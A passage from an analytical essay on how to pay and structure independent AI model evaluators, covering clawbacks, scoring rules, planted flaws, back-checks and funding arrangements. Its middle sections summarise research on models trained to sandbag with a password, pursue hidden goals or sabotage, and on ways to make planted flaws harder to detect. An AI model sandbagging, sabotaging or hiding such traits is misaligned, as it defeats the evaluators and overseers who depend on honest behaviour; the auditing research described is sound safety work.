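The buyer could instead ask the evaluator to deposit $1 million of its own money. A careful evaluator would then break even on a fee of $280,000, which covers its staff costs and an average loss of $80,000. But over ten evaluations it would have a 57% chance of losing at least one deposit through bad luck alone. If an evaluator had only $500,000 to lose, being careful would reduce its average loss by only $50,000, so it would do better to work less carefully and risk bankruptcy.

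Bova and colleagues acknowledge that private evaluators may refuse to join a scheme in which one missed failure could put them out of business. The most careful evaluators might well be the ones that refuse, if they best understand how much a good evaluation can miss. They also consider adding fines to the clawback, which can eliminate poor evaluators at all but the lowest levels of risk. But if good evaluators also fear large fines, nobody may take part.

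A buyer can check an evaluator's work less often if the penalty is higher. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies false claims for benefits and credit, which stop being profitable once the chance of an audit multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. The paper mentions Chinese export-control fines of up to ten times the illicit turnover, and with a penalty that high, auditing one case in ten would be enough. A small evaluator could not pay ten times its fee, so the buyer would have to check much more often.

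### Who discovers the missed flaws?

A clawback works only if somebody else finds what the evaluator missed. In the Bova model, the government does this by monitoring AI companies independently. To do that, real governments would need much of the expertise they hire evaluators to provide. A flaw may also take years to appear, and by then the evaluator may have spent the money or closed.

The developer will often be the first to learn of a missed flaw, and it has its own reasons to keep quiet. A clawback gives the evaluator a reason to keep quiet too, because an evaluator that returns to a model and finds its own earlier mistake would lose money by reporting it. The contract should therefore waive the repayment for mistakes that evaluators report themselves.

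Someone must also decide whether the evaluator should have found the flaw. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), which analyses penalties based on how AI systems turn out to behave, warns that a company can corrupt the whole scheme if it controls how outcomes are judged. It concludes that only an independent judge can prevent this, and that no statistical method can replace one.

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes a system for checking add-ons to language models, in which auditors put up a stake and lose part of it when they vote against the majority. In a simulation with 15 honest and 5 malicious auditors, fully honest auditors' stakes grew from 100 to 189 tokens over 600 rounds. Auditors who were right 80% of the time reached 148 tokens, while those who repeatedly voted maliciously depleted their stake and reputation.

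The paper's analysis of these incentives assumes that most auditors vote honestly and that their verdict is correct. That may be reasonable for malicious code that any competent reviewer would recognise. It is much less reasonable for a subtle danger in a new model, because an evaluator that was the only one to find the danger would lose money despite being right.

### Fixing what the evaluator looks at

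The best response is to fix the problems an evaluator finds, as some developers did after government tests. But safety work costs money, and a developer that knows where the evaluator will look can spend its budget there and neglect everything else.

*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models how a developer responds to a regulator that has limited capacity to investigate and sees only statistics blurred to protect people's privacy. In its example, a system can cause three kinds of harm, each starting at a level of 1, and the regulator considers the first three times as important as each of the others. If the regulator watches all three equally, the developer reduces each to about 0.84. If the regulator concentrates on the first, the developer reduces it to 0.69 but leaves the others at 0.95.

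Whether this is an improvement depends on the regulator's priorities, because the weighted total falls from 4.19 to 3.97 but the unweighted total rises from 2.51 to 2.59. Burnat and Davidson stress that the developer's response does not always make things worse. In this example it helps if the regulator has correctly identified the most important harm. The regulator may not have done so with a new technology, which is a reason to keep part of every evaluation unpredictable.

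Training a model to do well on known tests is a more direct version of the same response. A developer that knows the questions can improve the score without making the model safer. SecureBio's private tasks and the FrontierMath holdout set are safeguards against this.

### Limiting what the evaluator can find

A developer can also reduce the number of adverse findings by narrowing the evaluation. METR's first embedded assessment at OpenAI, for instance, was narrower than METR had proposed, although OpenAI may have had practical reasons for starting small.

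Weaker testing can make a report much more likely to understate a model's danger. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), each level of danger has a test sensitivity, r, and the evaluator reports the highest level it detects. If r is constant, the chance that the report understates the true danger by more than x levels is e^(−rx). Halving r from 2 to 1 therefore raises the chance of understating the danger by more than one level from about 14% to about 37%. If the developer rules out all tests of the most dangerous level, the report will never show that a model has reached it. Limiting how long evaluators have access has a similar effect, because the flaws that take longest to find go unreported.

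The form of payment affects how evaluators react to such limits. An evaluator on a fixed fee loses nothing by accepting a narrow scope and may welcome the lighter workload. A bounty hunter has fewer flaws to find and may go elsewhere. An evaluator facing a clawback has a reason to demand more time and wider access, which is an advantage of the scheme. But it could protect itself more easily by wording its clean report so narrowly that no later flaw would count as one it had missed.

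Developers can also wait for the results and then choose what to publish. For example, OpenAI's announcement of its permanent biology bounty does not say whether anyone won the earlier contests. A clawback gives evaluators no reason to object, because it doesn't penalize them for findings they reported but the developer left unpublished. Selective publication still weakens deterrence, because a developer that can keep findings private has less to fear from a good evaluator.

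### Avoiding discoveries that create a duty to act

Several AI companies have policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and require certain actions, some of them expensive, when a model crosses one. A developer that suspects a model is close to a threshold therefore has a reason to delay the test, choose a weak one or not ask an outside evaluator at all.

Bova and colleagues' paper on detection rates warns that competition can discourage strong evaluation methods while testing remains voluntary. A developer that searches thoroughly for dangers may have to delay its model while a less thorough rival releases its own. The paper gives no example of a company deliberately avoiding a discovery, but such cases would be hard to document because a skipped test produces no results.

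No way of paying an evaluator solves this problem, because the developer makes its choice before it hires one. A regulator could require certain tests before release and treat a danger nobody has tested for as unresolved. The developer would then gain nothing by staying ignorant, and would have a reason to hire an evaluator whose clean report others believe.

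## Can evaluators be paid for being right?

A bounty rewards an evaluator only for finding flaws, and a clawback penalises it only for missing them. A buyer could instead ask the evaluator how likely the model is to contain a serious flaw, and pay more the closer the answer is to the truth. The evaluator would then earn money for correctly reporting that a model is clean, as well as for correctly warning of a flaw.

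### Paying for honest probabilities

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score or a payment. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if they can expect a worse score from any other report.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the buyer deducts $10,000 for each percentage point of error, counting the truth as 100% if the model has a serious flaw and 0% if it doesn't. In the worked example, a careful evaluator that finds nothing believes there is about a 9% chance of a flaw. It would lose $165,000 on average by reporting 9% but only $91,000 by reporting zero, so this rule encourages it to report more confidence than it has.

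The quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score, uses the square of the error. The evaluator receives

pay = F − S × (p − y)²

where F is a fixed sum, S is the scale of the payment, p is the reported probability, and y is 1 if the model has a flaw and 0 if it doesn't. An evaluator that believes the probability is q can expect to lose

S × [q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²] = S × [q(1 − q) + (p − q)²]

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Honest reporting therefore pays the most, and *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) confirms that no other report does as well.

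The term q(1 − q) shrinks as the evaluator becomes more certain, so the evaluator has a reason to work. A careful evaluator finds a flaw 12% of the time, reports a probability of 100% and loses nothing. The other 88% of the time, it reports 9.1% and loses an average of 0.083 × S, for an overall average loss of 0.073 × S. A careless evaluator reports 18.4% in nearly every case and loses an average of 0.147 × S. Careful work therefore saves 0.074 × S, which covers its extra cost of $100,000 if S is at least about $1.35 million.

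This assumes that the evaluator does at least the careless amount of work. An evaluator that did nothing and reported 20% would lose 0.16 × S on average, hardly more than the careless one. For careful work to pay better than doing nothing, S would have to be about $2.3 million. A buyer that can confirm some testing took place can use the smaller figure.

Other rules may encourage more work for the same money. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) looks for the rule that gives forecasters the strongest reason to gather information that takes work to get, when payments have an upper limit. The quadratic rule is best in some settings and a logarithmic rule in others. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) finds that when forecasters gather information over time, a simple reward for guessing correctly draws the most effort only in some cases.

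In the worked example, a reward for guessing would pay $1 million for correctly calling a model flawed and $250,000 for correctly calling it sound. These payments would be enough to make careful work worthwhile and would put less money at stake than the quadratic rule. But the buyer would learn only whether the evaluator thinks the chance of a flaw is above or below 20%, which is too crude for many release decisions.

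### Where scoring rules fall short

The quadratic rule deters large lies much better than small ones. With S at $1.35 million, an evaluator that finds a flaw but reports a 9% chance of one loses about $1.1 million when the truth comes out, which is more than the $400,000 in future profit that an adverse report was assumed to cost it. But an evaluator that believes the chance is 9% and reports 1% loses only about $8,800 on average. An evaluator hoping for another contract might accept that loss if the developer would like to quote the lower figure.

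The rule also depends on someone eventually learning whether the model has a serious flaw. If only half of missed flaws ever surface, the evaluator gets its best score by reporting the chance that a flaw will surface. After a search that finds nothing, that chance is 4.5%, while the chance that a flaw exists is 9%. The contract should therefore state what the evaluator is predicting, such as whether anyone will demonstrate a serious flaw within two years. Readers should not treat that forecast as a measure of how likely the model is to be safe.

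Evaluators that can't afford large losses have a reason to exaggerate danger. After a clean search, an evaluator that honestly reports a 9% chance of a flaw would lose $1.1 million if one surfaced. Reporting 20% instead cuts that loss by about $250,000 and costs only $16,000 on average. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) studies which rules keep risk-averse forecasters honest and which of those best encourage them to gather information. A buyer that uses the ordinary quadratic rule with a small evaluator should expect the evaluator's reported probabilities to lean towards 50%.

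### Planting flaws that the buyer already knows about

If a buyer has flaws planted in a model, it can score an evaluator without waiting to learn which flaws are real. It could have a trusted third party train several defects into a copy of the model, give that copy to the evaluator, and count how many of them the evaluator reports. Any other flaw the evaluator finds in the copy can then be tested on the original.

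Forensic laboratories and airports already do something similar. The Houston Forensic Science Center slips made-up cases into its analysts' ordinary work, in fields from toxicology to fingerprints (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). The laboratory designs these cases to look real because analysts who know they are being tested may behave differently, which can make them seem more accurate than they are (*Blind testing in firearms* reviews the evidence). Many airports project images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage to keep security staff alert and identify those who miss too much.

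Suppose that, in the worked example, the buyer plants four flaws and evaluators find them at the same rates as real ones. Careful evaluators find an average of 2.4 and careless ones find 0.4. A bonus of $50,000 for each planted flaw found therefore gives careful evaluators an average of $100,000 more, which equals the extra cost of careful work.

The bonus stays at $50,000 no matter how safe the model is, because the evaluator always has something to find. But a bounty for real flaws has to grow as models become safer.

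A buyer also learns much more about the evaluator from planted flaws than from a clean report. A careful evaluator finds at least two of the four planted flaws 82% of the time, and a careless one only 5% of the time. If the buyer initially thought careful and careless work equally likely, it could be about 94% confident that an evaluator that found two or more had been careful. In the earlier example, a clean report on its own changed the buyer's estimate by only three percentage points.

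The buyer should vary the number of planted flaws and keep it secret, since an evaluator that knows there are four flaws can stop after finding four. The buyer should also plant some in every job, or at least not reveal which jobs have them. In baggage-screening studies, people miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they look at fewer objects before giving up. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, detection rates are lower when 2% of images contain a target than when 50% do. A success rate from jobs full of planted flaws may therefore overstate how well the same people search when they expect to find nothing.

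### Auditing exercises with planted flaws

AI researchers have shown that planting flaws in models is practical. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Anthropic later gave AI agents the same task. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents solved it 42% (Anthropic, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*).

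Evaluators did badly in a harder exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at the British AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to hide their abilities in tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging. The other team had to identify which models were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours, it had classified only one of the five correctly, because it missed one sandbagger and mistook all three ordinary models for sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, during which it was allowed to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

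The sandbagging models did worse unless the prompt contained a secret password, so the researchers knew their true ability. A buyer could use such models to pay for elicitation, which hourly fees reward poorly. If a model scores 60% with the password and an evaluator gets it to 55% without the password, the evaluator has recovered most of the hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct demonstration from the test restored the sandbaggers' full performance. They warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities without being set up to do so.

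Anthropic's own auditors did better with cruder flaws. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to conceal it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with these models and two harmless ones, and a human auditor, given two hours, judged all five correctly. The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear evidence about the other two was lost among thousands of conversations. The auditor found that evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. A buyer can't see that kind of effort, but can reward it by planting flaws and paying auditors who find them.

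The largest of these exercises, AuditBench, has 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, and the best additional tool raised this to 58%. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across all tools, agents succeeded in 51% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest.

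The size of the bonus depends on that variation. If the buyer plants flaws so subtle that careful evaluators find 20% of them and careless ones 5%, the bonus must rise from $50,000 to about $167,000 per flaw. A bonus for flaws that everyone or no one finds gives evaluators no reason to be careful. AI agents could help the buyer choose suitable flaws because they can attempt the same search many times, whereas human evaluators can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer.

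### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

An evaluator that can recognise planted flaws may look for those and neglect other flaws. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of neglect when a bonus depends on only part of a job.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 models trained on narrow subjects with that of the original models while both processed unrelated text. The differences often revealed the subject of the training. An AI agent given these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only send prompts, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

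The method needs the original model for comparison, so the buyer could prevent its use by withholding that model. This is harder with an embedded evaluator, which may have access to earlier versions of the model and records of its training. As an evaluator's access deepens, the planted flaws become harder to hide, and fewer people inside the company can be told about them.

Better training can make planted flaws less noticeable. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, although it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour. But *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that mixing in general chat data made the model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons.

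Two other techniques worked better. Training the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, instead of examples to imitate, preserved more of its medical knowledge. The other technique was to average the trained model's internal settings with those of the original. In one model with a planted bias about patients' age, moving the settings a fifth of the way back to the original barely changed how often the bias appeared and made the model's other behavior more natural.

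Even a well-disguised planted flaw may differ from the flaws that matter. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that researchers insert flaws deliberately, while a real problem may emerge gradually and affect many parts of a model, which could make it harder to find. Airport baggage screening has a milder version of this problem. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that some projected threats look unrealistic because of visual defects or implausible scenarios.

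A buyer should therefore treat the detection rate for planted flaws as a measure of diligence, and probably as an upper limit on the rate for real flaws. The buyer can also plant flaws outside the model. If the evaluator reviews a company's procedures, the buyer might insert a false claim into a draft safety report or a skipped test into a set of records. Planting these flaws requires no model training and leaves no traces in the model.

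### Charging for false alarms

A bonus for finding planted flaws encourages guessing. AuditBench allowed its agents ten guesses per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. This rule is reasonable for comparing tools, but an evaluator who was paid $50,000 for each correct guess and not penalized for wrong ones would use all ten.

The solution is to charge for wrong guesses, and the size of the charge determines how confident an evaluator must be before it speaks up. If a correct report earns B and a wrong one costs C, reporting pays when the evaluator's confidence is above t, where

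C = B × t / (1 − t)

With a bonus of $50,000, a charge of $50,000 would deter an evaluator that is less than 50% sure from reporting a danger. A charge of $12,500 lowers that threshold to 20%. Buyers worried about catastrophes should prefer the smaller charge, because a missed danger is far worse for them than a wasted investigation. They could also let evaluators list unproven suspicions separately, with no bonus or charge.

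The sandbagging exercise shows why reward schemes need to penalise false alarms. A team paid only for identifying sandbaggers could have earned the full bonus by accusing all five models. The organisers prevented this by asking for probabilities and requiring the team to give each sandbagger at least 90% and each innocent model no more than 50% to win. The quadratic rule would have had a similar effect. Accusing all five models with certainty gives an average squared error of 0.6, while admitting ignorance by giving each a 40% chance gives 0.24.

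The buyer must check that an alarm is false before charging the evaluator for it, since the evaluator may have found a genuine flaw that nobody planted. One of the supposedly harmless models in Anthropic's sabotage exercise gave a clearly misleading report when acting as a monitor. An evaluator that reported this would have deserved thanks and perhaps a bounty.

### Back-checks and agreement between evaluators

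A buyer can also hire a second team to repeat a random sample of evaluations. These back-checks work poorly if they compare only the final verdicts. Suppose a careful second team retests every model in the worked example, and its errors are independent of the first team's. It would catch a missed flaw in 4.8% of cases if the first team was careful, and in 10.8% if the first team was careless. The penalty for a missed flaw would have to be about $1.7 million to make careful work worthwhile, or $6.7 million if the buyer retested only one model in four.

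Back-checkers can learn more by reading the first evaluator's logs and repeating some of its attacks, because a lazy search always leaves evidence that it was lazy, whether or not the model has a flaw.

An alternative that might cost less than using a trusted checker is to hire two evaluators for the same model and pay them when they agree, which economists call peer prediction. The simplest version rewards carelessness, because two careless evaluators agree more often than two careful ones. More sophisticated versions subtract the agreement expected by chance, given how often each evaluator reports a flaw. The table applies one of these to the worked example.

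| What both evaluators do | How often they agree | Score after subtracting chance agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Search carefully | 90.4% | 0.115 |
| Search carelessly | 96.4% | 0.003 |
| Always report a clean result | 100% | 0 |
| Copy a meaningless signal that half of all models show | 100% | 0.5 |

The adjustment makes careful work pay better than careless work, but two evaluators can earn over four times as much by basing their reports on something irrelevant that both can see. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proved that this problem is unavoidable for a broad class of such schemes. In its main example, students grading one another's essays could give matching marks by counting grammatical mistakes instead of reading the arguments.

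AI evaluators would find it hard to invent a flaw this way, because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. Overall judgements of risk are more vulnerable. Two evaluators might run the same public benchmark, follow the same advice from the developer and reach the same reassuring but wrong conclusion without discussing it. Paying them for agreeing would then reward the mistake.

Carelessness can also persist once it begins. In the worked example, careful work raises an evaluator's score by 0.096 if the other evaluator is careful, but by only 0.016 if the other is careless. A payment just large enough to keep two evaluators careful would not be enough to make two careless ones become careful.

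Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme. The buyer checks a random sample of reports against those of a trusted evaluator, pays for agreement in that sample, and pays a fixed amount for the rest. Each evaluator then does best by being careful and honest, whatever the others do. The scheme also needed fewer trusted reports than combining the checks with any suitable form of peer prediction the researchers knew of. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) cites later work that reduced the number of checks by using peers' reports, so peer prediction may still help. But a frontier model may have only two or three outside evaluators, who know one another and use similar tools, and these are poor conditions for peer prediction.

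### A mixed contract

The designs that survive these objections can be combined. Consider a contract with these terms:

- The evaluator receives $110,000 when it delivers complete logs of an agreed set of tests.
- It earns $60,000 for each planted flaw it reports. The number varies between jobs but averages four.
- It pays $15,000 for each reported flaw that nobody can reproduce.
- After it reports, there is a 50% chance that an independent team will back-check its work. If that team judges the search inadequate, the evaluator forfeits all its pay for the job.

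Suppose back-checkers reject 80% of inadequate searches and mistakenly reject 5% of careful ones. The evaluator can search carefully, search carelessly, or pad a careless search with useless hours. It might also learn to recognise planted flaws. If it does, assume it can spend $120,000 on a search that finds 60% of planted flaws but only 10% of real ones.

| The evaluator's choice | Staff cost | Average profit without back-checks | Average profit with back-checks |
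|---|---|---|---|
| Careful search | $200,000 | $54,000 | $48,000 |
| Careless search | $100,000 | $34,000 | −$20,000 |
| Padded search | $200,000 | −$66,000 | −$120,000 |
| Search for planted flaws only | $120,000 | $134,000 | $32,000 |

The planted flaws make careful work more profitable than careless work, and padding loses money because the contract doesn't pay by the hour. Back-checks make it more profitable to look for other flaws too. Without them, the evaluator would earn the most by hunting only for planted flaws. Wild guesses also lose money. A guess with a 4% chance of being right loses an average of $12,000.

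The evaluator would receive about $248,000 on average. If each back-check costs $40,000, the buyer would spend about $268,000 plus the cost of planting the flaws. That is close to the $250,000 fixed fee in the earlier example, which made careless work the most profitable choice.

The contract depends heavily on competent back-checkers. If they rejected only 60% of the searches aimed at planted flaws, those searches would earn $58,000, and careful work would again earn less. The contract also fails if the developer decides who gets the next one. Adverse reports would then cost a careful evaluator an average of $48,000 in future profit, enough to eliminate its gain. An evaluator that searched only for planted flaws would still come out about $24,000 ahead.

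All of these figures come from invented detection rates, and nobody appears to have tried the whole package on AI evaluators. The closest real test is the trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat, which used back-checks and paid auditors for accuracy.

### Catastrophes and small evaluators

None of these contracts gives evaluators much reason to judge the chance of a rare catastrophe correctly. Suppose an evaluator believes that a model has a 1% chance of causing one but reports 0.1%. Under the quadratic rule with S at $1.35 million, this understatement costs the evaluator $109 on average. The buyer is also unlikely to notice it, because there is an 86% chance that none of fifteen such models would cause a catastrophe. If one did, recovering money from the evaluator would make up for little of the harm.

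Planted flaws don't fill this gap, because a buyer can plant only dangers that somebody has already imagined, and it can't safely plant some of those. For example, a model that really could help someone build a biological weapon would be dangerous to create and hand over, even as a test. For such risks, buyers can pay evaluators to search diligently but can't tie the payment to a correct answer.

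Small non-profits, by contrast, may be unable to cover their losses. The contributions METR received in 2024 would have covered about twelve of the $1.1 million losses that the quadratic rule can impose, with nothing left for salaries. Many evaluators are much smaller and could not survive even one such loss. The mixed contract puts less at stake, but if a back-checker wrongly rejected a careful evaluator, the evaluator would still have to cover $200,000 it had already spent on staff.

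Financial penalties also can't influence an evaluator like METR that accepts no fee, because the buyer has no payment to withhold. Such an evaluator could still agree to search for planted flaws and publish how many it found, which would help donors and readers judge its work. It should publish totals over many jobs, since even a careful evaluator would find at most one of four planted flaws 18% of the time.

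## Who should hold the money?

Even a well-designed contract fails if the developer decides who gets the next one. Someone other than the developer could choose the evaluator, pay it, or do both. The best evidence that this would help comes from a randomised trial with factories in Gujarat, India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested whether auditors would report more truthfully under a different arrangement.

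Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, and as little as $200 for some. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit businesses because accurate work wasn't profitable, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the trial's funders.

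This happened despite several safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate that they had to renew every two years and could lose for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the rules changed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
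- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average stayed at $900.

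The table gives the share of readings for particulates, an air pollutant, that were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported 93% of factories as within the particulate limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%.

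Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Under the new one, they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. The improvement therefore can't have come from better auditors signing up for the new system.

About six months after the last audit visits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few factories in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and capping those readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

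### Which part of the package worked?

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each change contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but factories still chose them, factories could still look for a lenient one. With back-checks but no random assignment, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and higher pay without back-checks could make cheating more profitable.

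The accuracy bonus may have made a difference. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Nobody randomised the timing of the bonus, so something else could have caused the jump. Back-checks seem to have mattered too. When the researchers began back-checking factories in the usual system, auditors became more accurate if one of their clients there had recently been checked.

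The higher fee alone is unlikely to have been enough to make auditors take proper measurements. Doing so cost an auditor about $520 more per factory than inventing them, while the new system paid only about $420 more than the usual one. Auditors would have made more money by continuing to invent readings, at least until they were caught.

AI developers might respond less to honest reports than the factories did. The regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten factories in the year before the trial, so an honest report could be expensive for a factory. An AI developer with a bad evaluation usually faces embarrassment and some pressure to fix the problem. Back-checks are also easier for pollution, since a second team can sample the same pipe with the same equipment. Two AI evaluators may disagree about how dangerous a model is even if both are careful.

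### A fund that the whole industry pays for

The central pool in Gujarat held money that the researchers had raised for the study, so the trial doesn't show where such money should come from in the long run. One possibility is a levy on AI developers. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company pay a fixed share, for instance 0.05%, of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators.

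At that rate, a company that spends $19 billion would contribute about $10 million, and one that spends $100 billion would contribute $50 million. At $268,000 each, roughly the cost of the mixed contract in the earlier example, $50 million would pay for more than 180 evaluations. But $50 million is only a quarter of what Anthropic alone expects to put into its arrangement with Accenture each year, which is $200 million. Unless the rate were much higher, developers could still spend far more on evaluators they chose themselves.

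Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, partly because competitors who pool resources can face antitrust problems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the companies together and provide the initial funding. Evaluators who work with a single company would rotate after a set period. They would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

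The fund would have its own principal-agent problem, because its managers would depend for money on the companies whose models they send evaluators to test. Suppose five developers each contribute $50 million. If one left, the fund would lose 20% of its income, while an evaluator that worked only for that developer would lose all of its income. Pooling weakens the threat of leaving but doesn't remove it. It also does little to help when all five developers want the same thing, such as shorter tests.

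A compulsory levy would stop developers from threatening to leave, but it would require a law. The levy would also need a better base than capital spending, because a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may record most of the cost as an operating expense and owe very little. A levy on all spending on computing for AI development would be harder to avoid.

In the long term, Anthropic would prefer evaluations to be paid for with pooled or government money. This would settle who pays but not who picks the evaluator, which is at least as important. If a developer could choose any evaluator and send the bill to a common fund, evaluators would still have to please developers to get work. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, and they also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

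### Government testing

A government can test models with its own staff, or choose and pay private evaluators. Thurnherr and colleagues compare these options for the closely related job of developing evaluations. Government institutes offer security, independence from AI companies and access to classified information, but they are expensive and do little to help outside evaluators grow. Working with contractors brings in specialists but takes more coordination.

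Thurnherr and colleagues also cite a study of nine auditing systems in other industries. Public bodies, or private firms they appoint, tended to do more of the auditing when risks were high and information was sensitive. Both conditions apply to tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. According to the same study, however, too much public involvement can make a system less efficient. Governments are also often slow to build expertise in a new field.

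A government could run the tests and charge developers for them. Developers would then supply the money without controlling it, and taxpayers wouldn't have to bear the cost. Thurnherr and colleagues note that one can argue developers should pay most of the cost because they gain the most from advanced models.

But the government has its own interests. Ministers may want their country's AI companies to grow, and they set the institute's budget. CNBC reported that President Trump recently praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave the companies alone. An institute under such a government might hesitate to publish a finding that justified intervention. A budget fixed for several years and a legal right to publish would give it some protection.

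More government testing may also achieve little by itself. In a second experiment in Gujarat, the regulator increased its own inspections of each factory from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited these factories for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis Duflo and colleagues found no significant fall in pollution. They suggest that several steps still separated an inspection from the threat of a penalty. A government institute's findings may likewise change little unless they lead fairly directly to a delay, a fine or a required repair.

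### Donors and their investments

Donations let an evaluator work without charging anyone. In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie called this support unpredictable and too small to sustain a robust field of evaluators. METR's fundraising in 2026 suggests that money may now be less of a problem for the best-known evaluator, but less famous ones may still struggle to attract donors.

The most common objection to donors is that the field has few of them and some have ties to AI developers. The mapping of evaluators' funders described earlier found that funding was highly concentrated, and critics of METR point to its connections with Anthropic's investors.

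A donor's financial tie to a developer could influence an evaluator even if the donor never mentions it. If a donor holds $100 million of shares in a developer and an adverse report lowers the company's value by 1%, the donor loses $1 million. An evaluator that knows this may worry about its next grant, just as a paid evaluator worries about its next contract. METR's rules on donations, as written, do not seem to cover an outside investor in an AI company.

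There are good replies to this objection. A donor who only wanted to protect an investment would have little reason to fund a search for dangerous flaws. The donor's shares could also lose far more value if a flaw surfaced after release than if evaluators found it earlier. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR's donors expect leniency towards Anthropic, although one example isn't conclusive.

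Donors may also push evaluators in the other direction. Many AI safety donors give because they think AI is dangerous, and they may be more impressed by an alarming report than by a reassuring one. This doesn't necessarily cancel out the effect of their investments, because an evaluator could exaggerate the dangers of AI in general while going easy on one company.

Evaluators could reduce both problems by publishing their donors' stakes in AI developers and by limiting how much of their income comes from any one donor. Multi-year grants would also help, because a donor couldn't withdraw the money after one unwelcome report.

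Donors could also pay for checks on evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, AI companies, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of the quality of audits. A foundation might, for example, pay for planted flaws and back-checks across the whole field, which would help readers judge every evaluator, including those the foundation doesn't support.

### Insurers

Insurers have a direct reason to want accurate evaluations, because they pay for some of the damage when an evaluation misses something. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of steam boilers. After an explosion at a German brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that inspected and insured boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the organisations that now inspect cars, medical devices and many other products.

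In the worked example, careful work cuts the chance of missing a flaw from 18% to 8% and costs an extra $100,000. Suppose each missed flaw has a 10% chance of leading to a claim for the full amount of the policy. With a $100 million policy, careful work saves the insurer $1 million on average, so the insurer should be willing to pay for it. With a $5 million policy, it saves only $50,000, so the insurer would prefer careless work. The policy has to be worth at least $10 million before the insurer, like the public, prefers careful work.

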